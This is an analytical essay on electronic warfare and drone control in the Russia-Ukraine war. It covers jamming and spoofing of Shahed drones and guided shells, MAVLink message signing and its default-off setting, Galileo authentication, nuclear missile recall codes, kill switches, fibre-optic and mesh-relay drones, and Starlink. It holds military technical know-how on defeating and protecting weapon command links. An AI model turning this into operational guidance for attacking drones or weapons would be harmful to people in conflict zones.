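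Digital video resists interference better than analogue, but it costs more and arrives later. Schwennesen compares a delay of 100 milliseconds for digital with 20 for analogue. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about two metres in the extra 80 milliseconds, which is enough to miss a hatch or a doorway. He found analogue video still largely dominant on front-line FPV drones, whereas Molloy describes a steady move to digital. Both may be right, since the army they describe buys from more than 500 manufacturers, by Molloy's count.

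A noise jammer has limited power, so if it must cover ten times as wide a range of frequencies, it can put only a tenth as much power into each part of that range. Molloy reports that Ukrainian FPV drones worked mainly in two bands in 2023 and had spread across 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Jammers along the front could not cover all of that.

Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using these drones, and he blames buildings and hills as well as jamming. When buildings or hills were in the way, his team's pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped it would coast the rest of the way. Terminal guidance would help in these cases even without jamming, so its appeal doesn't by itself show how much jamming there is. A fibre-optic cable would also help, as long as it didn't snag.

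### How many Shaheds did interference stop?

Interference with Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones has mostly targeted satellite navigation, because the original model had no command link. For a while, Ukraine's Air Force published figures that seemed to show how well this worked. Its nightly reports counted drones that were shot down separately from those "lost in location", which had disappeared without reaching a target. The Ukrainian News Agency reported that Russia launched 112 drones on the night of 19 May 2025, and that air defences shot down 41 and another 35 were lost.

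The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* compiles figures from such reports and other public sources for 1 March to 12 May 2025. Of 7,974 drones launched, 999 hit their targets, Ukraine downed at least 4,188, and 2,785 (35 per cent) were lost. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, which reports on work by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, gives a higher share for a different two-month period and attributes the losses to electronic warfare.

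That attribution is doubtful because the launches include decoys, cheap drones that imitate a Shahed to draw fire. A decoy that nobody shoots at may fly until its fuel runs out. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, estimates that 59 per cent of the drones launched in the spring of 2025 were armed strike models, a proportion taken from official figures for later in the year. On that estimate, about 3,300 of the 7,974 drones were decoys, more than the total number lost. Decoys alone could therefore account for every lost drone, although they probably don't, since Ukraine shot down many of them. The count of lost drones can also understate the effect of interference, because if interference pushed a drone off course and a gun crew then hit it, the Air Force would have listed it as shot down.

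In May 2025 the Air Force changed the format of its reports, citing new Russian tactics and the growing number of drones and decoys. Later reports combine drones shot down and drones suppressed in one figure. In one report, carried in Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces destroy 54 Russian UAVs*, the Air Force says it "shot down/suppressed" 54 drones and that seven got through. Anokhin's tables for 2025 count every drone that failed to hit as an interception, so they don't show jamming's share either. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026) also reports that under the old method a drone could drop out of the totals by crossing from one region into another.

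What remains is the hit rate, which rose sharply during 2025:

| Month in 2025 | Drones launched, with decoys | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 90 | 3.4% |
| February | 3,904 | 102 | 2.6% |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 9.0% |
| April | 2,422 | 379 | 15.6% |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 11.5% |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 18.7% |
| December | 5,131 | 886 | 17.3% |

CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* gives a similar range of 15 to 20 per cent. Anokhin, who compiled the figures in the table, thinks better antennas contributed to the rise. Newer Shaheds carry antennas with 16 elements, which can favour signals from the satellites and suppress those from a jammer on the ground. But he also lists targets closer to the front, cameras and modems that let operators steer around defences, and above all the number of drones, which exhausts the defenders. The rate more than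 tripled between February and March, which seems too abrupt for a gradual change of antennas to explain fully.

Ukrainian officials and engineers agree that the antennas have made jamming harder. In Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection*, the Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says it now takes more stations to suppress a Shahed. Ifri's interviewees at a Ukrainian research institute considered ordinary broadband jamming of satellite navigation largely ineffective against the newest Russian equipment, and said this was forcing a shift towards spoofing.

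Even so, Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, claims in Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems* that electronic warfare accounts for more than half of all enemy aerial targets stopped, but he gives no method. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, quotes the commander of the Air Force's drone defences as saying that interceptor drones, which ram their targets or explode beside them, make 30 per cent of all kills. If both men were counting the same targets, less than a fifth would be left for guns, missiles and helicopters combined. More likely they were counting different things, and Skoretskyi may have included small drones at the front.

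The interceptors also rely on radio links, and Russia has begun to jam those links. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Ukraine found jammers on the rear of some Shaheds in the spring of 2026. An American analyst thought the early results were mixed.

So the share of Shaheds that interference stops is unknown. In the spring of 2025 it may have been anywhere from a few per cent to a third or more, and nobody can work out a later figure from the merged reports.

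### American shells and rockets

The sharpest publicly recorded declines in accuracy are for American weapons that steer by satellite navigation and have no command link. Ifri reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A shell's misses are fairly easy to attribute to electronic warfare, because air defences rarely shoot shells down and there is no pilot to make mistakes.

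The causes of missed targets are harder to separate for GMLRS, a guided rocket. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a newer RUSI study that uses data from Ukraine's armed forces. The share of successful hits fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. The researchers say electronic warfare played a significant part, but Russian air defence crews also learned to intercept the rockets, and Ukraine had trouble fixing the coordinates of its targets.

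The same study found that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones against a well-defended site in Russia, about ten usually arrive. That figure reflects the combined effect of missiles, guns and interference, and does not cover undefended sites.

Weapons such as the Excalibur artillery shell complicate the argument that vulnerable command links push armies towards autonomy. Excalibur's crew does not control it after firing, but interference still ruined its accuracy.

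### Drones that come down in the wrong country

A drone that goes off course still carries its explosives. Ihnat said that a suppressed Shahed won't hit its target and "hopefully crashes somewhere in a field". For the defender, this is usually better than letting the drone reach the city or power station it was heading for. The Institute for Science and International Security recorded none of the drones launched between March and mid-May 2025 as having returned to Russia or Belarus. The 2,785 lost drones therefore presumably came down mostly in Ukraine, but the institute's tally does not record what they hit.

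In May 2026, Lithuania blamed Russian spoofing for Ukrainian drones that strayed across borders, one of which hit a Latvian oil depot. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn similarly attribute an explosion in a Romanian port to a Ukrainian sea drone that veered off course because of electronic warfare. All three have worked for the US Department of Defense, but they give the case one sentence and do not explain whose interference it was or how they know.

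In both places the damage was in a country that was not fighting, and the army that sent the weapon had not chosen the target. The people behind the interference had not really chosen it either, because a false position can push a drone away from a refinery without anyone deciding where it will land.

States can also use interference as an excuse for an incursion. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the chief of the Belarusian general staff said that drones had lost their way because of electronic warfare by both sides. The Polish government rejected this and called the incursion deliberate. A radar track alone cannot settle such a dispute, because a drone following a false position may fly the same course as one sent across the border on purpose.

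## How a weapon can tell a real command from a forged one

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a drone a message in the right format, so a correct format does not show that the operator sent it. The operator needs something an enemy does not have. In most schemes this is a secret key, a long random number that the ground station and the drone both store before the flight.

The ground station combines each order with the key and puts the result through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any input into a number of fixed length. The station sends that number, or part of it, with the order as a tag. The drone repeats the calculation using the order it received and its own copy of the key. If the tags match, the order came from somebody who holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way, because changing a single digit would produce a completely different tag. An eavesdropper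 can read the tag but cannot work out the key from it.

But a recording of a genuine order also carries a valid tag, so the ground station includes a counter or time stamp in the calculation, and the drone ignores orders older than the last one it accepted. An enemy cannot put a new time stamp on an old order, because the tag would no longer match.

### The MAVLink scheme

MAVLink is an open message format for small drones. The two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use it to exchange orders and status data with the ground. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), MAVLink's first version had no authentication. The second version offers optional message signing, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes in full.

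The key is 32 bytes long. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message: one for the number of the radio link, six for a time stamp and six for the tag. The tag is a shortened hash:

```
tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + time stamp)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit result, of which MAVLink keeps less than a fifth to save space. The time stamp counts in steps of ten microseconds from the start of 2015, and must rise with every message. Suppose an operator orders a drone to turn back. The drone discards the order if any of these is true:

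- the tag differs from the one the drone has calculated
- the time stamp is older than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link
- the time stamp is more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

The link number is needed because a drone may have two radios, one slower than the other. Without separate counts for each link, the drone would reject a genuine order that arrived over the slow link after a newer message had arrived over the fast one. The drone also saves the time regularly so that restarting it does not set its clock back and make old orders look new.

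A 48-bit tag has 2⁴⁸ possible values, so a random forgery has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of passing. An enemy who sent a thousand forgeries a second would need about 8,900 years on average to get one accepted. At that rate, the chance of even one success during a half-hour flight is about 1 in 160 million.

These odds hold only if the enemy doesn't have the key and the drone rejects every message that fails the check. MAVLink lets builders make exceptions for some unsigned messages, such as those that arrive over a USB cable or those that show the position of a lost drone whose key has become corrupted. Its guide says a system must reject all other unsigned messages, because otherwise signing has no benefit.

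### Why cheap drones often go without it

Message signing is off by default in the PX4 autopilot. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the drone accepts every message until somebody loads a key and turns signing on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (March 2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known weaknesses, rated this lack of authentication by default as critical. An advisory from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, repeats PX4's recommendation to sign messages on every link except USB.

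Part of the explanation is that message signing creates extra work for developers. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* lists the code they must still write, including code to receive the key, save it and decide which unsigned messages to accept.

Distributing the keys is a bigger job. Molloy's figure for Ukraine was more than 200,000 drones a month, most of which fly once. Each drone and its operator's ground station would need the same key before take-off. MAVLink recommends loading keys over a cable, so somebody has to handle every drone. A single key for the whole fleet is easy to manage, but losing it could expose every drone to forged commands. If each drone has its own key, a brigade that wants to fly any of 200 drones from any of 20 ground stations has to load all 200 keys onto every station, which makes 4,000 copies. A mistake would leave a soldier with a working drone that rejects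 his commands.

Authenticating commands is also harder when parts come from different suppliers. MAVLink software that does not support signing has to discard signed messages, so one older component can stop a drone from communicating with its ground station. Ukraine's hundreds of drone manufacturers would all have to implement the same scheme correctly.

In a coalition the problem is partly one of trust, because anybody who can check a tag with a shared key can also make one. An army that gives an ally the key to verify a drone's status reports also lets that ally command the drone. Public-key signatures avoid this, because the sender signs with a private key and everyone else checks with a public key that cannot sign anything. These signatures are longer, typically 64 bytes compared with MAVLink's six, and slower to compute. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air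 Vehicles* (2025), a survey of defences, therefore favours using public-key methods to set up a shared key and faster shared-key methods to protect the messages. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025) proposes a way to enrol another organisation's drones by radio and replace the shared keys in every session, which would remove much of the work with cables.

A front-line unit also gains little from authentication if the enemy rarely forges orders. Leaving it out of a drone that costs a few hundred dollars may be sensible, but only while the enemy keeps relying on jammers.

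### What a valid tag does not prove

Authentication does not get an order through jamming. If a drone receives only noise, it has nothing to check, and if it receives a damaged order, it correctly discards the order. In either case, the operator loses control just as completely as if the orders were unsigned.

Signing also does not protect the key in a captured drone. The drone has to store the key to check tags, and many small attack drones come down where enemy soldiers can collect them. According to PX4's documentation, someone with physical access to the vehicle can switch signing off. This matters little for a drone the enemy already has, but the same key may protect others still flying. PX4 also rejects key changes while a drone is ready to fly or in the air, which prevents tampering in flight but forces a compromised fleet to land before it can get new keys.

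Designers can limit the damage by giving each drone its own key and letting keys expire quickly. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* also uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences in the chip. The drone can regenerate part of its secret when needed, so it keeps less in memory for a captor to read.

The check also has to run all the way from the operator's station to the drone. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments over a 5G network in which the operator's screen showed a normal session while the drone carried out an order altered along the way.

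Finally, a tag shows who sent an order but not whether the order was a good one. If an enemy deceives the operator, the operator may sign a valid command to attack the wrong building. Authenticating the return link as well would expose substituted video, but not a decoy such as a wooden tank, because the video of it would be authentic.

### Authenticated satellite navigation

The shared-key method does not suit public navigation signals because millions of receivers would need the key, and anyone who extracted it from one of them could forge signals. Galileo, the European system, avoids this problem by broadcasting a tag first and releasing its key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message and checks the tag when the key arrives. By the time an enemy learns the key, receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with it. Receivers authenticate the keys themselves through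 a digital signature that only Galileo's operators can produce.

The public service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, it became operational on 24 July 2025 after a public test phase that began in November 2021. The European Commission (2025) introduced it as a response to spoofing that was causing position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without users realising.

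OSNMA authenticates the data in the message, such as the satellite's orbit and clock. It does not authenticate the signals' arrival times, which a receiver uses to work out its position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a further service in preparation that would authenticate this ranging part on another Galileo signal. Until then, OSNMA makes spoofing harder but does not rule it out. GeoConnexion notes that OSNMA does not protect against jamming either.

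OSNMA also covers only Galileo for now, although its operators plan to add authentication for GPS data. An official US advisory board has recommended a comparable service for civilian GPS receivers with an internet connection, according to the RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025). Armed forces should in any case be wary of relying on a public service. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA, when used alone, to purposes that do not affect the safety of human life.

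Military GPS offers stronger protection because the ranging signal itself is encrypted. A receiver needs a secret key to recognise the signal's pattern, and an enemy without the key cannot produce a convincing copy. But keys must be distributed, and users need special receivers whose supply the United States controls. Encryption does not make the signal stronger, so an enemy can still jam it. The Excalibur artillery shell uses the military signals, but Russian interference threw most rounds off target in 2023. The protection is also lost if a receiver switches to civilian signals when it loses the encrypted ones, as some experts suspected the RQ-170 did.

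### The recall dilemma

An operator may want to stop a weapon after launch because civilians have appeared near the target or the launch was a mistake. The receiver that makes this possible also gives the enemy something to attack. An enemy who can forge the abort order can use this safety device to defend against the weapon. Nuclear planners have argued about this problem for decades, and their debate is the most developed.

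Under positive control, the system adopted for bombers, crews attack only if they receive a further order after take-off. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, written at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, notes that the United States formerly kept 30 per cent of its bombers ready to fly to safety on this basis. Missiles, by contrast, cannot be recalled or given new targets after launch, and they carry no self-destruct mechanism (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

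An enemy can stop an attack under positive control by jamming the link, because the weapon needs a signal to proceed. If the weapon instead proceeds unless it is recalled, jamming only ensures that it arrives. The designer of a recall system can therefore worry much less about jamming by the target country than about forged orders.

The physicist Sherman Frankel examined that danger in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He noted that test missiles already carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to make every effort to destroy a nuclear weapon launched by accident or without authority. The United States had still not put radio-triggered explosives on its armed missiles.

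Frankel proposed storing a random 32-bit number in each missile as its destruct code. A computer could quickly broadcast all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible codes, so he would have the missile listen only for short periods and accept only a few attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing the code. Because the codes are random, intercepting one would reveal nothing about the others. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter on a distant satellite could reach a missile in flight.

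He considered espionage a more serious risk than guessing. He proposed changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting each one so that no single centre held all of it. These measures do not eliminate the risk, and Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

Frankel's answer was a second code that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided on war, after which a stolen destruct code would be useless. This largely meets the military objection, but leaders could no longer recall a deliberate attack they came to regret. The second code must also be protected, since a rogue officer who had it could make an unauthorised launch unstoppable. Frankel would therefore keep those codes high in the chain of command.

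Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that former senator Sam Nunn revived the idea of self-destruct devices for nuclear missiles in 2001, as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence. Karas, writing at about the same time, explained why the military had resisted. An adversary might break the codes, and fitting every missile and building a network to reach them would be expensive. Commanders would gain only a few minutes. The country under attack might also detect the launch and fire back before it could confirm that the first missiles had been destroyed.

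Better cryptography addresses only the first of these objections, which is the focus of *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, a technology executive, argue that officials have grossly underestimated how well engineers can now secure a radio channel. They propose a one-way link with codes programmed just before launch. They estimate that an intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one for about half that, with radio contact possible for most of the flight.

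*The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024) describes the danger that a president with less than ten minutes to decide on a launch will authorise one in response to a false alarm. Frankel thought a destruct system would add about 20 minutes for finding the mistake. He mentioned the objection that a president who could abort missiles in flight might use them to "play chicken", but thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unlikely. No code can solve the problem Karas raised about the other side firing first.

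The dispute stems from what Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, calls a tension between the risks of deliberate use and those of accidents. American practice leans towards caution before launch. Matthew Costlow, writing for the Arms Control Association, says the Air Force requires software safeguards that make a launch far easier to block than to permit. The preference reverses after launch, when nothing can stop the missile.

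### Kill switches in ordinary weapons

The same dilemma arises when an army loses its weapons on the ground. In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the American-supplied equipment of three Iraqi divisions, including tanks and helicopters. That year, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that makers should consider building in a way to disable such weapons remotely. He acknowledged that a switch might fail when needed, and was even more concerned that an enemy might hack it and use it.

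One of his designs doesn't need a "stop" order. The weapon has an expiry date and keeps working beyond it only if it receives a coded renewal signal from a satellite. An enemy facing the weapon gains nothing by forging a renewal, since that would only keep it working. But he can try to block the real signal, so the designer has to choose the renewal interval carefully. If renewals last 30 days, an enemy must jam every signal for up to a month to disable a tank, and a thief can use a stolen tank for up to a month. A shorter interval gives thieves less time but makes jamming more dangerous.

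Zittrain also asked who should hold the kill switch. It could be the army that bought the weapon, the government that supplied it or even the United Nations Security Council. Authentication can enforce any of these choices, but it cannot show which is right. A buyer may reasonably worry more about its supplier disabling the weapon with a valid command than about an enemy forging one. Zittrain warned that kill switches might encourage more arms transfers, and that the world would be worse off if people then learned to bypass them.

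### How much of the fear remains

Authentication protects almost completely against an outsider who has only a transmitter. The remaining dangers are stolen keys, insiders and faulty software. Borja and Ramana summarise a US government audit which found that the Department of Defense had fielded a generation of insecure weapon systems after neglecting their cybersecurity for years. Allen and Levin assume in their proposal that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. Algorithms can also turn out to be weaker than their designers believed, which is a good reason to keep a weapon's algorithms replaceable.

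The acceptable level of this risk depends on how much damage a forged abort order could do. A stolen set of destruct codes might disable much of a country's nuclear deterrent at once, but if each drone has its own key, the army would lose only one drone to a stolen key. Recall is also more useful on a slow weapon. Frankel noted that a cruise missile takes hours to reach its target and could be ordered to fly to an uninhabited area instead of blowing up. Much the same is true of a long-range drone. For such weapons, the fear of forged orders is a poor reason to give up the command link, since removing it also removes the operator's chance to correct a mistake.

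## Links that are hard to jam

Authentication does not protect a link from jamming, so an army that wants its operators to stay connected has to change the link. It can run a cable to the drone, relay the signal through other drones, send it by satellite, or have the operator work with much less data.

### Fibre-optic drones

A glass fibre thinner than fishing line connects a fibre-optic drone to the operator's control unit. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone, so the drone doesn't have to drag it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains that the spool and a converter replace the radio parts. The converter turns electrical signals into light and back, so one fibre carries both the operator's commands and the drone's video.

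A jammer on the ground can't affect either link. An enemy also can't watch the video or forge an order without getting hold of the fibre, so the cable provides much of the protection of authentication without any keys. The drone doesn't need a clear line of sight to its pilot either. One of Molloy's interviewees describes flying down hallways and stairs into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. Crews also land these drones near a road and watch through the camera until a vehicle comes past, and a person still decides whether to attack it.

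German engineers built wire-guided bombs in the Second World War, but long fibres used to cost too much for cheap drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 in 2022, when the company made its first fibre-optic drone. By January 2025, a kilometre of standard fibre cost 16 yuan ($2.33) in China, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* (2026).

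Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in its Kursk region, after Ukrainian troops crossed the border in August 2024. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did, and withdrew after seven months. Conditions favoured the drones because the Ukrainians depended on a single supply route.

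Both armies now use fibre widely, but the published shares are hard to compare. In January 2026 a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up at most 15 per cent of all drones along the whole front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. On the Russian side, Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* cites an estimate of 60 per cent of FPV drones in certain key sectors. The January figure probably includes drones that only carry out reconnaissance, which would explain part of the gap.

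Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026) reports that the agency supplied more than 92 per cent of that number in under four months of 2026, an average of at least 86,000 a month.

In January 2026 most units flew fibre-optic drones to distances of 15 to 25 kilometres. Some teams reached 40 to 50, and Molloy cites reports that Russia is extending the range to 65. But a longer fibre is heavier, which leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries. Ukrainska Pravda puts the weight of a spool at more than a kilogram, and Militarnyi's *Kazakh Citizen Becomes Leading Importer of Optical Fiber for Russian Drones* puts it at about two. The Ukrainian firm F-Drones chose a small drone and a short fibre. *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (Mukhina,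 2026) describes a model that carries one kilogram and is small enough for several to fit in a rucksack, but has a range of only six kilometres on fibre. Russia, by contrast, stepped up its use of fibre on the Molniya, a larger fixed-wing drone, in November 2026, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

Trees can snag the fibre at any range. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to avoid this, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Manufacturing faults also bring drones down, because the fibre has no protective sheath and a single kink or overtightened turn on the spool can ruin it. A drone with an unjammable link can also miss its target. One source in The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) says that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80 per cent of the time and Russian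 ones one time in four, though this is a single estimate from one side.

Fibre has also become expensive again, partly because data centres need it. The Chinese news portal China.com reported in November 2026 that good fibre had risen from about $4 a kilometre in the spring to nearly $30. In Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*, a Ukrainian manufacturer reports a tenfold increase. At $30 a kilometre, the fibre for a 20-kilometre flight costs $600, which can be more than the rest of the drone. At the January 2025 price for standard fibre, it would have cost $47.

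Most of the fibre comes from China, which ships far more to Russia than to Ukraine. According to Washington Post figures quoted by Euromaidan Press, China shipped about 528,000 kilometres of fibre to Russia in August 2025 and 116 kilometres to Ukraine. Ukrainian manufacturers can also buy Chinese spools online, so they may get more than the second figure suggests. An army that uses fibre to avoid jamming comes to depend on a foreign supplier.

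### Better radios, relays and mesh networks

Engineers can also make a radio link harder to jam. A frequency-hopping radio forces a jammer that doesn't know its pattern to spread its power over many channels. A directional antenna concentrates the signal towards the drone and, when receiving, picks up signals from that direction more strongly than others. One of Molloy's interviewees uses better antennas and signal boosters to fly a Mavic, a commercial camera drone, up to 15 kilometres instead of its normal 3. Flying five times as far takes 25 times the signal strength, and the interviewee says it works only with luck and no enemy interference. A directional antenna helps least with the video the pilot receives, because a jammer near the target is often in the same direction from the pilot as the drone.

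None of this gets a signal past the horizon. An army needs a relay for that, such as a drone that hovers high enough to reach both the pilot and the attacking drone and repeats their messages. dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* explains that in a mesh network, ground stations, repeaters and the attacking drones all relay messages for each other. If one of them drops out, messages can take another route. Shorter hops also strengthen the signal. Replacing a single 150-kilometre path with five 30-kilometre hops makes the signal at each receiver 25 times as strong with the same transmitters.

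Russia uses mesh radio to steer its Shahed-type drones. According to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026), which summarises a study by a Kyiv research group, chains of relays now hold a stable connection 150 to 175 kilometres beyond the farthest ground station, about twice as far as in 2025. A drone 150 kilometres from its ground station would need to fly above 1,300 metres for a direct link, by the rule of thumb for the radio horizon. A relay lets it fly lower, where it is harder to detect.

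Each hop adds delay, and video quality and delay now limit the drones' range. Russian crews therefore use them mainly against stationary targets, such as railway and fuel installations. bne IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that they are trying to overcome this limit.

Some claims about mesh networks are overstated. Euromaidan Press writes that a jammer has to silence every drone in the network. That may be true for shutting down the whole network, but a defender can stop one drone by drowning out only its receiver. The large jamming system in Kyiv works against this kind of remote control. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) says the drones stay under control even when 80 per cent of them are shot down. That is plausible only if they fly close together, because in a chain with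 30-kilometre gaps, losing one relay may break the link.

A drone with several kinds of link is harder to cut off. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian carrier drone, the RD-8, that reportedly takes two FPV drones up to 150 kilometres and can use radio, Starlink or mobile phone networks. Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards. Ukraine can't shut down its phone network to stop them without cutting off its own people.

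### Starlink and the company that runs it

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Its satellites orbit about 550 kilometres up, so an order from an operator to a drone in the same region travels little more than 1,100 kilometres through space, compared with 72,000 by geostationary satellite. The delay is short enough for live piloting. A Starlink terminal aims its beam at the sky, which makes it hard for a jammer on the ground to drown out the satellite's signal.

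Ukrainian forces use Starlink to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where they have no other secure network, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An analyst says in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that it also lets operators steer sea drones and identify targets from their video. SpaceX has never officially sold the service in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and used them to relay drone video. At the end of 2025, Russian troops began fitting the terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) that these drones were hard to shoot down because they flew low, resisted jamming and had an operator steering them in real time.

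On the night of 24 July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's own software, not an attack, cut off Starlink along the entire front for about two and a half hours. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews had flown combat missions without video. Another commander told reporters that his unit had postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio. Starlink failed again along the whole front in September, for about half an hour.

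At the start of February 2026, SpaceX began blocking Russian forces' Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request, and the Ukrainian government ordered a "white list" of terminals that may connect. The company could not switch Starlink off over the battlefield because Ukrainian troops were using it too. Civilians register a terminal at a public service centre, while soldiers do so through a secure military system (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*). On 5 February, Ukraine announced that Russian forces had lost access (The Washington Times, 2026). An anonymous source on Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian assaults had become less frequent in some areas, but the Ukrainian command had reason to present the block as a success.

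A private provider therefore holds part of the control over these weapons. It can end the connection, which leaves the operator unable to see the target or call off the attack, though it doesn't choose targets or give orders to fire. Encryption and authentication don't prevent this, because the provider can cut the link without reading or forging anything. The white list gives Ukraine a say in who may connect, but SpaceX still provides the connection. After the block, its chief executive Elon Musk wrote "Let us know if more needs to be done" (TechSpot, 2026). Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in parts of Ukraine in 2022, which SpaceX called inaccurate. Even if he never gave that order, an army that relies on Starlink has to allow for a shutdown.

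After Russia lost Starlink, its developers sped up the move to mesh radio, Euromaidan Press reports, replacing one command link with another rather than simply giving up on operators. Russia is also working on its own satellite network, which would put its government in the position SpaceX holds now.

### How little data an approval needs

A pilot who steers by video needs a constant stream of pictures, but a person who only approves or rejects a target needs far fewer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned for this in its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme, which developed software for groups of drones that fly where interference rules out remote control. Atherton, a journalist at the military technology site C4ISRNET, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as saying that the programme's specifications required developers to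 assume no more than 50 kilobits a second back to a human commander. Scharre thought this could carry a snapshot of a military object "maybe every other second".

The arithmetic supports his claim. Fifty kilobits is 6,250 bytes. A small black-and-white picture, 320 by 240 pixels at one byte per pixel, takes up 76,800 bytes, and ordinary compression can shrink it to about a sixth of that. The reply, made up of a target number, a yes or no, a time stamp and an authentication tag, fits easily into 50 bytes.

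| Data sent | Size in bytes | Time at 50 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture, uncompressed | 76,800 | 12 seconds |
| The same picture, compressed | 12,800 | 2 seconds |
| Signed approval | 50 | 0.008 seconds |
| One second of video at 2 megabits a second | 250,000 | 40 seconds |

Two megabits a second is a modest rate for video, but it is 40 times the 50 kilobits a second that CODE allowed for. At 25 frames a second, a 50-kilobit link would leave 250 bytes for each frame, about three lines of printed text.

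A slow link is also harder to jam. If a transmitter sends a fortieth as many bits per second at the same power, each bit lasts 40 times as long, so the receiver collects 40 times as much energy per bit and can tolerate roughly 40 times as much noise. Since signal strength falls with the square of the distance, the same jammer would have to move to about a sixth of the distance to break the link.

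But nobody can fly a drone using one still picture every two seconds. In that time, a drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres, and a car at 50 covers 28. The drone therefore has to steer itself, find possible targets and choose which part of the picture to send. Atherton describes the operator's new role as supervisory. More autonomy in flying and searching can thus let a person still decide whether to attack when the link can't carry live video. But that person has to judge from a small, grainy picture that software has selected. It may show a truck clearly enough but not whether the people next to it are soldiers.

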